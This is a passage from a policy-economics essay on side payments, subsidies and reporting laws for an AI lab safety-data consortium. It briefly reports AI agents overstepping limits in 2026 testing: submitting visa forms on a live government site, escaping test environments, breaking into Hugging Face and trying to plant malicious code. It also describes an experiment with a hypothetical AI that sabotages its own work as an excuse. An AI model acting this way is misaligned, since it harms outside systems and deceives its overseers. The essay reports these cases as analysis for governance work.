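In the three-firm model, every firm leaks at the same rate. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that when two firms differ only in how much they leak, a firm prefers not to join its rival if it leaks little itself and the rival leaks a lot. It already has most of what the rival knows, so sharing mainly gives away its own secrets.

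Suppose both firms start with a unit cost of 100, with demand and research costs as in the three-firm example. The secretive firm leaks a fifth of its research, and the open firm leaks four fifths. If they agree to share everything but each still sets its own budget, the secretive firm loses about 283 and the open firm gains about 625. Atallah did not include side payments, so in his model the firms fail to cooperate. If the open firm paid the secretive firm between 283 and 625, both would gain from sharing.

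This case suits an AI consortium better than the three-firm reversal does, because it doesn't require the firms to set their budgets jointly. If they did, the secretive firm's loss would fall to about 113, and the open firm could still cover it easily. But the payer need not be the stronger lab. A lab that publishes detailed tests and safety reports might have to pay a secretive competitor of the same size, which could fairly be called a reward for secrecy.

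### When one lab's accident harms the others

An accident at one company can hurt its competitors, because customers may lose confidence in that type of product and governments may respond with rules for everyone. A stronger lab might then pay a rival to join because it expects the shared data to prevent some of the rival's accidents. But an accident can also help competitors, since frightened customers may switch to them. The best evidence on which effect is larger comes from older industries.

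Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States and 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they compared every other firm's share price over the following five days with the price expected from general market movements. An average accident, which injured three or four employees, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%.

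Before December 1984, an accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3%. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. For the next five years, an average accident anywhere in the industry cost the other firms about 1.1%. The American chemical companies' trade association then set up a safety and public-outreach programme called Responsible Care. After that, the loss to other firms became negligible.

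Barnett and King also found that an accident hurt other firms less when the company responsible was a member of the programme. A firm's own membership gave it no detectable extra protection from accidents elsewhere. So a chemical company benefited when its competitors joined, whether or not it had joined itself. This gives existing members a reason to pay for a rival's entry, but also gives the rival less reason to join unpaid.

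But Responsible Care may have worked by reassuring the public rather than by preventing accidents. Earlier studies found that members did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that the programme reassured people through plant tours, contact with local officials and quick communication after an accident, though they did not measure these activities directly. If they are right, a consortium whose engineers exchange confidential data would not bring the same benefit, because the public would not see the exchange.

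Product recalls in other industries have had similar effects. Barnett and King cite a study in which one drug company's recall lowered the share prices of 50 competitors by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. In these cases, at least, competitors lost more from the damage to the industry than they gained from any customers they picked up.

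American nuclear operators drew the same lesson from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over a hundred interviews and describes it as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The institute's founding chairman told Rees that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

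As far as these accounts show, the operators did not pay reluctant companies to take part. The plants fund the institute themselves. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that liability law had in effect made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside the institute would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. Shared harm therefore gave the operators a strong reason to bring everyone in, but they could do so through insurance, which was cheaper than a subsidy. AI labs currently have no comparable way to pressure an outsider to join.

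*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with American participants on whether people blame AI systems in general for what one of them does. In the first, 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either downloaded ordinary software and did its job, or deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. People who read about the misbehavior thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, whether it was a chatbot or a human.

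In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about AIs or humans as a whole. One assistant's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of the whole group when the assistant was an AI, but not when it was human. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and others on government welfare programmes, with over 3,000 participants. In those experiments too, people generalised more from one AI's mistake than from one person's.

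These experiments measure opinions about imaginary assistants. They don't show that a customer would cancel a contract with one lab because of another lab's accident, and business customers may know the products well enough to tell them apart.

In a recent example of shared regulatory harm, one lab's mistakes brought a new demand on all AI developers. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, officials processed none of them and the department said nobody had compromised its systems. The White House's AI task force still responded by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic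 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, also trace the government's more active stance to the incidents Anthropic had reported. However, a duty to report is a mild burden compared with a ban or a licence.

In its October filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The warning appears among 93 pages of risk factors, and companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so readers can infer little from it about how likely Anthropic considers such an event.

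So far, share prices are of little use for estimating what one lab loses when another has an accident. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to measure how exposed American companies are to news about different AI risks. Investors priced exposure to some kinds of risk but not others. The study covers the stock market as a whole, so it cannot measure the loss to a single lab from a rival's accident.

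Even if accidents hurt everyone, the company responsible usually suffers most. If safety data would prevent enough of the rival's accidents to interest the leader, they should interest the rival even more, and it would join without being paid. The exception is a rival much smaller than the leader. Suppose the leader is worth ten times as much as the rival, and an accident at the rival causes losses like those from accidents in the years after Bhopal, 1.1% for the leader and 1.4% for the rival. The leader then loses almost eight times as much money as the rival. A small lab could reasonably decide that better safety data weren't worth the trouble, while the leader would gladly pay it to join.

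### When disclosure is expensive

Legal risk and the other costs of disclosure can also reverse the direction of the payment. In the earlier example of two unequal firms, the leader had four units of know-how and the rival had one. In units of 1/9, pooling lowered the leader's profit by 64 and raised the rival's by 161.

Now suppose that disclosure costs the rival 180, so joining leaves it 19 worse off. Suppose also that the rival would have fewer accidents inside the consortium, which saves the leader 100 in shared harm. The leader loses 64 from stronger competition, so it gains 36 overall. Both firms are better off if the leader pays the rival between 19 and 36.

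Other figures lead to quite different results:

| Rival's disclosure cost | Shared harm the leader avoids | Rival's gain or loss from joining | Leader's gain or loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | +111 | −64 | Rival pays a fee of 64 to 111 |
| 100 | 100 | +61 | +36 | Rival joins without any payment |
| 180 | 100 | −19 | +36 | Leader pays 19 to 36 |
| 220 | 100 | −59 | +36 | No payment is large enough |
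| 180 | 50 | −19 | −14 | Neither firm wants the deal |

If the leader avoids 100 in shared harm, paying the rival to join makes sense only when disclosure costs the rival between 161 and 197. The rival joins anyway if its cost is lower, and if its cost is higher, the leader would have to pay more than the rival's membership is worth. A leader that doesn't know the rival's disclosure cost could easily offer money to a lab that would have joined without it.

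A saving of 100 is also large, about 35% of the leader's profit of 289 before pooling. Even if an accident would wipe out that profit, to save that much the rival's membership would have to make the accident about 35 percentage points less likely. Barnett and King measured losses of only around 1% of a firm's value. But they excluded Bhopal itself as too extreme, and an AI disaster on that scale might lead governments to close down a whole line of business.

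The leader needs a smaller saving from avoided accidents if the data have less commercial value. When each firm's stock of know-how was a quarter as large, pooling cost the leader 11.5 out of a profit of 138. Cutting the chance of a ruinous accident by about 8 percentage points would offset that loss. A realistic case for paying would therefore involve records that hardly help a competitor sell its products but could prevent a very serious failure.

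The evidence on how much disclosure harms a lab is mixed. Curi and colleagues describe how Anthropic's report in October led to new demands from the White House, and another lab may have concluded that it is safer to keep quiet. But Barnett and King cite research in which companies that were open about an accident faced milder public reactions. A confidential report to a consortium should also do less harm than a public one. And if a lab has to report an incident to federal officials anyway, telling its competitors' safety teams adds less risk than it otherwise would.

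### Publishing safety findings for free

A leader can make a rival's models safer without bringing it into a consortium, by publishing its own safety findings for everyone to use. Labs already do this to some extent. Hoefer notes that Anthropic announced the visa incident and several other unintended actions by its models during testing. Its competitors could read about them without giving anything in return.

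Publication reduces the leader's profit from competition more than pooling does, because the leader gives away its data and gets none in return. In the example with stocks of 4 and 1, the rival would end up with 5 units of know-how and the leader would still have 4. The leader's profit would drop from 289 to 169, a loss of 120. Even if publication prevented the full 100 of shared harm, the leader would be 20 worse off, and it would rather pay the rival 19 to join.

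When the data have little commercial value, however, the leader may gain more by publishing than by paying the rival to join. With stocks a quarter as large, publication costs the leader only 22.5. If it still prevents 100 of shared harm, the leader gains 77.5. Suppose that joining a consortium would cost the rival 50 in legal risk and other disclosure costs, leaving it 13.7 worse off after its gain from the pooled data. A leader that paid exactly 13.7 would gain 74.8, slightly less than from publishing, and would also have to negotiate a contract and check that the rival kept to it.

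That calculation assumes the rival's models become safer only because of what the rival learns from the leader. Some accidents may be preventable only if the leader or other labs see the rival's own records, for example when the rival has noticed a new kind of failure but hasn't understood it. If preventing half of the 100 in harm depends on those records, publication prevents only 50 and gains the leader 27.5. Paying the rival 13.7 to join would still gain the leader 74.8.

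But the rival may refuse such a low offer. It knows that if the talks failed, the leader would gain by publishing, and the rival could then use the leader's findings without disclosing anything. It would gain 42 that way, so it would want at least 55.7 to join. The leader would then gain at most 32.8 from a deal, only 5.3 more than from publishing. If the rival lost 56 from disclosure instead of 50, no deal would gain the leader more than publishing.

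A leader could bargain harder if the rival believed the leader would withhold its findings. That threat is difficult to make about safety data, because the leader would be allowing accidents that hurt its own business as well as other people, and it would look very bad if the threat became public. As in the example of the secretive and the open firm, a lab that publishes most of what it knows also has little left to offer a rival in exchange for the rival's records.

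A stronger lab does better to publish its findings freely than to pay a rival to join if the findings have little commercial value and the rival's own records would prevent less harm than they would cost the rival to disclose. Paying can still make sense when the rival has seen failures that nobody else has, or when the stronger lab's data are too commercially valuable to give to every competitor.

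It also holds for some material that nobody should publish. A working jailbreak or a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would help an attacker as much as a safety team. A leading lab can still give such material privately to a competitor for nothing in return, and the Frontier Model Forum's planned pilot of sharing with non-members might permit something similar. Giving the material privately protects the rival's users without a side payment, but, like publication, it doesn't get the rival to share its own records.

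## Can a payment hold the consortium together, or would public money or a legal duty do better?

When one lab pays another, the deal holds as long as both gain. In a consortium with several members, any member can also leave and stop sharing its records while the others continue. So a payment to a reluctant lab has to leave every member that helps fund the payment better off than it would be outside the consortium.

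### Do outsiders lose or gain when others share?

In *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997), Yi distinguished agreements that hurt outsiders from agreements that benefit them. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, give examples of both. Countries in a customs union drop tariffs on each other but keep a common tariff on everyone else, so a country outside loses trade and wants to join. Firms in a cartel cut their output to raise the price, and a firm outside can free ride by selling as much as it likes at the higher price. Agreements tend to take in everyone when they hurt outsiders and to stay small when they benefit them.

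Eyckmans and Finus classify research ventures as harmful to outsiders when no knowledge leaks out and beneficial to them when imitation is easy.

In the six-firm market from the earlier sections, each firm starts with one unit of know-how, five firms pool theirs, and the sixth stays out. If a share *s* of each pooled unit leaks to the outsider, its unit cost falls by 5*s*, while each member's falls by 4. A cut in a firm's own cost raises its output six times as much as an equal cut in one rival's cost lowers it. The outsider gains only if 6 × 5*s* is more than 5 × 4, so more than two thirds of the pooled know-how must leak.

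That calculation covers only competition for customers. Leaked safety data can also prevent accidents at the outsider. Suppose half of the data leaks and this reduces the outsider's accident costs by 5. The table uses the larger of the two markets, where *A* is 40.

| Share that leaks | Production saving per unit of know-how | Outsider's change in profit from sales | Accident losses avoided | Net effect on outsider |
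|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −7.7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −7.9 | 5 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.0 | 5 | +3.0 |

An outsider therefore benefits from the consortium if much of the shared data leaks and the data have little commercial value. Published tests fit that description fairly well. Confidential jailbreaks and incident records leak much less, so an outside lab would miss most of them. It could still benefit if members had fewer accidents, since the chemical industry's experience suggests one company's disaster can hurt all the others. The Frontier Model Forum's planned pilot of sharing with non-members would also give outsiders more data.

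If outsiders lose, a consortium can usually rely on their wish to join. The harder case is the one where they gain.

### Can any division of the gains keep everyone in?

In 1983 d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark defined a cartel as stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. A firm that considers leaving assumes that the remaining members will stay together. If members can pay one another, this leads to a simple test of whether they can all be kept in:

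members' total payoff ≥ the sum of what each would get by leaving alone

If the consortium's total payoff is smaller than the sum of what its members would each get outside, every possible division leaves at least one member better off outside. If the total is large enough, the consortium can give each member what it would get outside and divide the remainder. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, showed that a rule of this type stabilises every group that any other rule could. Eyckmans and Finus add that how members divide the remainder does not affect which groups are stable.

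To illustrate the test, suppose there are six labs, and each lab's shared records are worth 1 to every other member and 0.5 to a lab outside the consortium. Sharing costs five of the labs 2 each, including staff time and legal risk, and costs the sixth lab 4.

| | Each of five labs | Sixth lab | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the others' records | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of sharing | 2 | 4 | 14 |
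| Payoff inside | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Payoff from leaving alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

The sixth lab would leave unless it received at least 1.5. Each of the other five can give up 0.5 before it would rather leave, so together they can pay up to 2.5. Any payment between 1.5 and 2.5, shared equally by the five, keeps all six labs in.

The five labs would together gain 5 from the sixth lab's entry, because each of them would earn only 2 in a consortium of five. But they can't offer the whole 5, because a lab asked to contribute more than 0.5 would do better to leave and let the other four pay. Members can therefore free-ride on the side payment as well as on the data.

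If a second lab also has a sharing cost of 4, the total payoff drops to 14, while the outside payoffs still sum to 15. The two labs with that cost need 3 between them, and the other four can spare only 2, so no payment works.

A smaller consortium wouldn't hold together either. Each member gets half a unit more from every other member's records than it would get outside. The four cheaper labs and one costly lab would therefore gain a combined 10 from belonging, but sharing would cost them 12. The four cheaper labs alone would gain 6, at a cost of 8. If only one lab were costly, the five cheaper labs could barely hold together without it, because their combined gain and cost would both be 10.

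Whether a payment helps depends on leakage, the share of the records' value that reaches outsiders. When joining is costly for one of the six labs, that lab joins without payment if leakage is a fifth or less. Above about 53%, no payment can keep all six in. Side payments are useful only between those two figures, and nobody has measured the leakage for real safety data.

Unequal costs do not always make cooperation harder. Weikard found that large groups of unequal players may well be stable if they divide the gains properly, in contrast to earlier results for identical players. Caparros and Finus (2016) found that when everyone's protection depends on the weakest participant, inequality could even help cooperation if transfers were well designed. That could apply to AI if an accident at the least careful lab brought a backlash against every lab.

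Transfers may not bring everyone in, though. Eyckmans and Finus describe a climate model they developed with Carraro, in which the largest stable agreements included only four of six world regions, even under their sharing scheme. In an invented example with four players, they found that well-chosen transfers could hold three together and achieve 75.5% of the greatest possible total payoff. The best conventional rule they tried could sustain only a pair, with 45.3%. A formula that members find fair may therefore fail where payments based on what each lab would get by staying out would succeed.

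### Pretending to be reluctant

To set payments based on outside options, the members must know how much each lab would lose by sharing its data. Outsiders can't easily judge a lab's legal risk or how embarrassing its records would be, and a lab that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate both.

Suppose each of the six labs has a true cost of 2. Each would earn 3 inside the consortium and 2.5 outside, so all of them would join without payment. If any one of them claims a cost of 4 and the others believe it, they may offer that lab a payment of 2. It would then earn 5, and the others would earn 2.6 each.

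If two labs do so, the totals appear to be 14 and 15, so the members conclude that no payment can work and the talks fail, although the true total is 18. The same can happen if one lab really has a cost of 4 and another pretends to. The true total is then 16, which is enough to keep everyone in, but the false claim hides this. A lab that sees the talks failing could back down, though it would have to admit that it had exaggerated.

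*Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) shows that the prospect of side payments can weaken cooperation even when nobody lies. In the paper's model, countries that sign a climate agreement pay the others to cut emissions. A country that refuses to sign is fully compensated for its own cuts, benefits from everyone else's, and avoids contributing to the payments. Refusing also has a drawback, such as the discomfort of breaking a social norm, which grows with the number of signatories.

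Their numerical example gives the following results. The emissions figures assume that the best outcome for the world would be a 60% cut and that each country would emit 1 if it ignored the environment altogether.

| Countries | Signatories without payments | Signatories with payments | Emissions without payments | Emissions with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.08 | 6.16 |
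| 20 | 14 | 3 | 13.94 | 17.69 |

With 20 countries, payments reduce the number of signatories from 14 to three. Emissions rise by about a quarter, even though the 17 non-signatories are paid to cut theirs.

Hoel and Schneider found that payments make no difference with eight countries or fewer, because they assumed such strong pressure to sign that every country would have signed anyway. There are only about eight leading AI labs, but they may not feel much pressure, given that several have stayed outside the Forum without obvious harm. Hoel and Schneider also assumed that payments would not make refusal more respectable. If payments did have that effect, as seems likely when labs get paid for refusing, the incentive to sign would be weaker still.

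The comparison with AI is imperfect because those payments go to countries that stay outside, whereas a consortium would pay a lab to join. In both cases, though, it is better to be the one receiving the money. A consortium could announce that it never pays, which would remove the reward for pretending to be reluctant, but in the six-lab example it would then lose any lab whose cost really was 4.

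### When labs can form rival groups

The stability test assumes only one consortium. If labs can also form a second one, they may never settle into any arrangement. In Belleflamme's four-firm example, each additional member lowers the four firms' unit costs by 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively. He also considers a reduction of 2 instead of 3 for the second firm.

All four firms might start out together. Working through Belleflamme's formula one move at a time gives this sequence:

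1. The first firm leaves, because it gets little from the group and its membership strengthens its rivals.
2. The second firm leaves the other two and joins the first.
3. The third firm moves over to them, since a group of three lowers its costs more than a group of two.
4. The fourth firm, now alone, follows. All four are together again, and the first firm wants to leave.

No other arrangement is stable either. In this case a small side payment would solve the problem. If the market size *A* is 50, the first firm gains only 1.16 by leaving the full group, while the fourth firm loses 119.84 as a result. The fourth firm could pay the first to stay, and no other firm would then want to leave on its own.

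AI labs could be in a similar position if the planned standards body started its own exchange of records alongside the Forum's. A lab that got little from one group could then threaten to join the other, which would give it more bargaining power when it asked for money.

### Other ways to close the gap

Side payments alone cannot hold the consortium together when two of the six labs have a cost of 4. The table shows how some other measures would change the totals.

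| Measure | Total payoff inside | Sum of payoffs from leaving alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 | No payment works |
| Government adds 1 | 15 | 15 | All can stay, with side payments |
| Government pays half of every member's sharing cost | 22 | 15 | All join without side payments |
| Open membership | 14 | 15 | No payment works |
| Law makes every lab do half the work of sharing, inside or out | 14 | 7 | All join without side payments |

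The half-cost subsidy and the legal duty each raise the payoff from joining by 8 relative to staying out. The subsidy costs taxpayers 8, while the legal duty imposes its cost on the labs even if they stay out.

### Public money

A government that knew each lab's cost would need to spend only 1. The four low-cost labs would contribute 2, the government would add 1, and the two high-cost labs would receive 1.5 each. *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements* (Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, 2006) proposes combining members' money with outside funds in this way to make climate agreements hold.

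In practice, a government would know no more about a lab's true cost than the lab's rivals do. Reimbursing half of every lab's documented expenses would be simpler, but it would cost eight times as much. It also would not cover some labs' main worries, such as embarrassment or a possible lawsuit, because labs can't document these as expenses.

The case for public money is that most people an AI accident could harm don't work for or own shares in an AI lab. The example counts only the labs' payoffs, so it understates the value of a working consortium. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, makes a similar argument about basic research. When much of the knowledge leaks out, an industry-wide research group is best for society, but free riding means it rarely forms, whether or not members can turn others away. Yi concludes that subsidies could widen participation.

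The US government tried something close to this with the Advanced Technology Program, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 1991 until it ended in 2007, the program paid half the cost of selected research joint ventures, awarding them more than $2.4 billion in total. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) uses a 2004 survey of 397 participants in 142 of these ventures, almost all of those funded from 1991 to 2001.

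The subsidy attracted private money. An average firm added $1.04 million to its initial share of about $1.03 million, so firms paid roughly two thirds of the cost. But by the time of the survey, the ventures' revenue from new products had reached only 9% of their original budgets. Just to recover the money invested, they would have needed future revenues 13 times what they had earned so far. Adams and Link thought this implausible, even though 42.5% of participants still expected some revenue over the next five years.

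Adams and Link blame rivalry between the partners. Almost 82% of participants reported that their partners' research complemented their own, yet 31% had new intellectual property that was not protected. Firms did the research together and then developed products separately to avoid splitting the revenue. Adams and Link expect ventures between suppliers and their customers to do better, because both sides profit if the product succeeds.

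Revenue is the wrong measure for a safety consortium, which could succeed without selling anything. The loss of intellectual property is more relevant, because an AI lab might fear it when handing test results to a competitor. A subsidy can compensate a lab for that risk without reducing it. The survey also covers firms that had chosen to take part, about 70% of them as founders of their venture, so it is poor evidence on whether a subsidy would persuade a lab that had already refused.

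### Opening the doors, or waiting for everyone

Open membership helps when members would otherwise keep out a firm that wants to join. In the six-lab example, the costly labs stay out by choice. Open membership may even encourage them to wait, because they can get the leaked benefits now and still join later.

*Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) compares six sets of membership rules for agreements that benefit outsiders. It finds that agreements are easier to sustain when members can refuse entry and when forming a group requires more consensus.

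Under the most demanding rule, sharing would begin only if all six labs signed. If one refused, no shared records could leak, and every lab would get 0. If two labs had high costs, they would each earn 1 by signing and the other four would each earn 3, so all six would sign without any payment. Labs would also gain nothing by exaggerating their costs, because even a lab with a cost of 4 would rather sign than see the agreement fail.

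The labs have to believe that the others would call it off. If only one lab has a high cost, the other five can earn 2 each without it, so they would be tempted to go ahead. With two high-cost labs, the threat is more believable because the remaining group would probably collapse anyway. Withholding safety data would still look bad, as it would for a single leading lab.

### A duty to report

Reporting laws can make membership more attractive without any threat from the other labs. If a lab has to investigate an incident and write it up for a regulator, sending a version to the consortium takes little extra work. Broader laws therefore reduce the work a lab can avoid by staying out.

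California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among the incidents covered a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley also allows the public to report incidents.

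The state may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, but the law does not set up an exchange between competitors. Large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows only staff with a specific need to know to see reports on internal use, which protects the labs but prevents their rivals from learning anything from the reports.

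The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. On 23 July 2026, two members of the US Congress and four co-sponsors introduced a bill that would cover independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026).

Many of the records a consortium would want fall outside these duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident. If a law requires reports only after death, injury or catastrophe, a lab can keep most near misses to itself. It can also withhold test sets and routine evaluation results, because they are not incidents.

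*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an incident that exposed gaps in the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry. The public has learned of recent incidents mainly through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the labs' own announcements.

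The brief recommends extending the duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Those changes would bring the legal duties much closer to the work a consortium member does. In the six-lab example, a law that covers only a tenth of that work lowers the sum of the outside payoffs from 15 to 13.4, just enough to make side payments feasible again. The two costly labs would join without payment only if the law covered at least 37.5% of the work.

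GovAI also proposes trialling safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. If legal protection cut each costly lab's sharing cost from 4 to 3, the total payoff inside the consortium would rise to 16, and side payments could again hold the group together. A safe harbour costs the government little and makes it harder for a lab to pretend that legal risk keeps it out. The protection would have to cover reports to the consortium as well as to regulators. It would not help a lab that is really worried about competitors learning what it can do.

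A lab can comply with a legal duty by filing a brief, uninformative report, and members of a voluntary arrangement can evade sharing in the same way. The six-lab example assumes that members share their records. If a lab could join, receive everyone else's records and send nothing useful in return, it would earn 5 instead of 3, and neither a subsidy nor a side payment for signing would change that. GovAI suggests specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which would make an uninformative report easier to expose.

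A government could also collect records from organizations that use AI. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international AI incident-reporting pilot on 28 October 2026 at a meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that participating countries would agree on common categories and find secure ways to exchange the information. Wong said that businesses and governments using AI also encounter serious failures and near misses, many of which they currently have no duty to report.

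If the pilot went ahead, customers would reveal some of a reluctant lab's failures, and the consortium would have less reason to pay for the lab's records. But customers rarely see a lab's internal tests, so the lab would still hold records that no other source could supply.

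## What if the value of a lab's data depends on who else contributes?

The six-lab example assumed that each lab's records are worth the same to every other member, however many members there are. The joint venture models make a similar assumption when they measure know-how in units that can be added together. This is rarely true of safety records. A new lab's records may repeat what the members already know, confirm something they only suspected, or be useless because nobody can compare them with the rest.

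Many records will be duplicates, like the jailbreaks that several labs have already found. But a second report can help confirm a finding, because a single odd event may come from a mistake in one lab's set-up. If the same thing happens at another lab with a different model, a shared weakness becomes much more likely.

*The Economics of Social Data* (2020) draws a similar distinction for data about consumers. It finds that when everyone's data measure the same underlying thing, the last person's data add almost nothing once the group is large. When people have only a data-collection error in common, a company learns nothing about a given person from other people's data alone, but combining them with that person's own data helps it estimate and remove the error. Evaluation results can work the same way. If a model fails a hacking test, its developer can't easily tell whether the model is weak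 or the test is broken. If six labs' models all fail at the same step, the test is more likely to be at fault, but the labs can discover this only if they all ran the same test.

### How six labs might notice a flaw

Suppose that all the labs' models share a flaw, and each lab independently has a 0.2 chance of seeing it in a year of testing. If one report is enough to alert everyone, the chance that *n* labs detect the flaw is

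1 − 0.8ⁿ

If it takes reports from two labs before anyone recognises the flaw as general, the chance that exactly one lab sees it also has to come off:

1 − 0.8ⁿ − *n* × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

| Labs in the consortium | Chance if one report is enough | Added by the latest lab | Chance if it takes two reports | Added by the latest lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
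| 3 | 0.488 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.102 | 0.181 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.082 | 0.263 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.738 | 0.066 | 0.345 | 0.082 |

If one report of a flaw is enough, each new lab adds less than the last, because an existing member is more likely to have seen the flaw already. If two reports are needed, a new lab can make a difference only when exactly one existing member has seen the flaw. The chance of that rises from 0.2 with one member to 0.41 with four or five, so the fifth and sixth labs each add about twice as much as the second. From the seventh lab onwards, each lab adds less than the one before.

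Labs that test in similar ways tend to see the same flaws. For example, each lab might have a 0.4 chance of seeing any given flaw in one half of all flaws and no chance of seeing those in the other half. The average chance is still 0.2, but the sixth lab now adds only 0.016 to the average chance of detecting a flaw if one report is enough, and 0.052 if it takes two. A lab with unusual customers or testing methods may therefore be worth more to a consortium than a larger lab that resembles the existing members.

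Incompatible formats do the most damage when detection requires more than one report. Suppose six labs define incidents so differently that only half their reports are usable. If one report is enough, their chance of detection falls from 0.738 to 0.469. If two are needed, it falls by two thirds, from 0.345 to 0.114. In the two-report case, agreeing on a format would add 0.230 to the chance of detection, while recruiting a seventh lab instead would add only 0.035. The Frontier Model Forum's common ratings for jailbreaks could therefore be worth more than another member.

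### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, models from several labs entered real outside systems while the labs were testing them. GovAI describes agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project. Each developer had logs of what its own model did, and the affected companies had records of the intrusions.

A lab that looked only at its own case could reasonably have blamed one badly built test. Comparing several cases raises the possibility that labs isolate their tests in the same inadequate way, or that models from different companies share a tendency to carry on when they reach a real system. Voluntary investigations into some of the incidents produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer important questions. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent that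 took it. Without them, a company that has been broken into may not realise that its records and a lab's logs come from the same event.

The value of a record like this can change quickly. In the two-report example, five members that don't yet know what they have seen would expect a sixth lab to add 0.082 to the chance of recognising the flaw. If they hold exactly one report, the sixth lab adds 0.2. Once they hold two, it adds nothing to that chance, although in practice a third case might still help them find the cause. A lab's record of a matching incident is therefore worth most after the first disclosure and much less after the second.

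### What the last lab can ask for

To turn these chances into payments, suppose recognising the flaw in time saves each lab 100. Five labs have already joined the consortium, and a lab outside it sees only its own records. The example leaves out any effect on competition for customers.

| | One report is enough | It takes two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most that each member should pay for the sixth lab's entry | 6.6 | 8.2 |
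| Most that all five should pay together | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| Sixth lab's own gain from joining | 53.8 | 34.5 |
| Payment if the lab and the members split the gains equally | Lab pays 10.5 | Lab receives 3.2 |

The payment changes direction even though the sixth lab is identical to the others and loses nothing by disclosing. When one report is enough, the lab gains more from joining than the five members together gain from its entry, but when two are needed, the members gain more.

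Disclosure costs strengthen the case for paying. If disclosing its records costs the sixth lab 60, it needs a payment of at least 6.2 to join in the first case and 25.5 in the second. The members can afford either payment, but as in the stability test, a member that could leave and still benefit from the others' work would contribute less than its full gain.

A lab can also do better by joining late. When two reports are needed, the most that existing members should pay a new lab rises from 4 for the second lab to 41 for the sixth. When one report is enough, the limit still rises, from 16 for the second lab to about 33 for the fifth and sixth, because more members share the payment. But if every lab waits for a better offer, the consortium never starts.

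The six labs can't all collect the price that the last one to join could ask. Take a cloud company that has no records of its own and would also save 100 by recognising the flaw. Suppose each lab charges the company for the value its records add to those of the other five labs. When one report is enough to recognise the flaw, the total bill is 39.3, below the 73.8 that the records are worth. When two reports are needed, the company buys nothing, because the bill is 49.2 and the records are worth only 34.5.

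### Returns to scale in pooled know-how

The venture examples so far had constant returns. Yi also gives examples with decreasing returns and increasing returns, where each extra unit of know-how is worth more than the last. The table applies his results to eight firms that can refuse one another entry to a venture, in a market large enough for all of them to keep selling.

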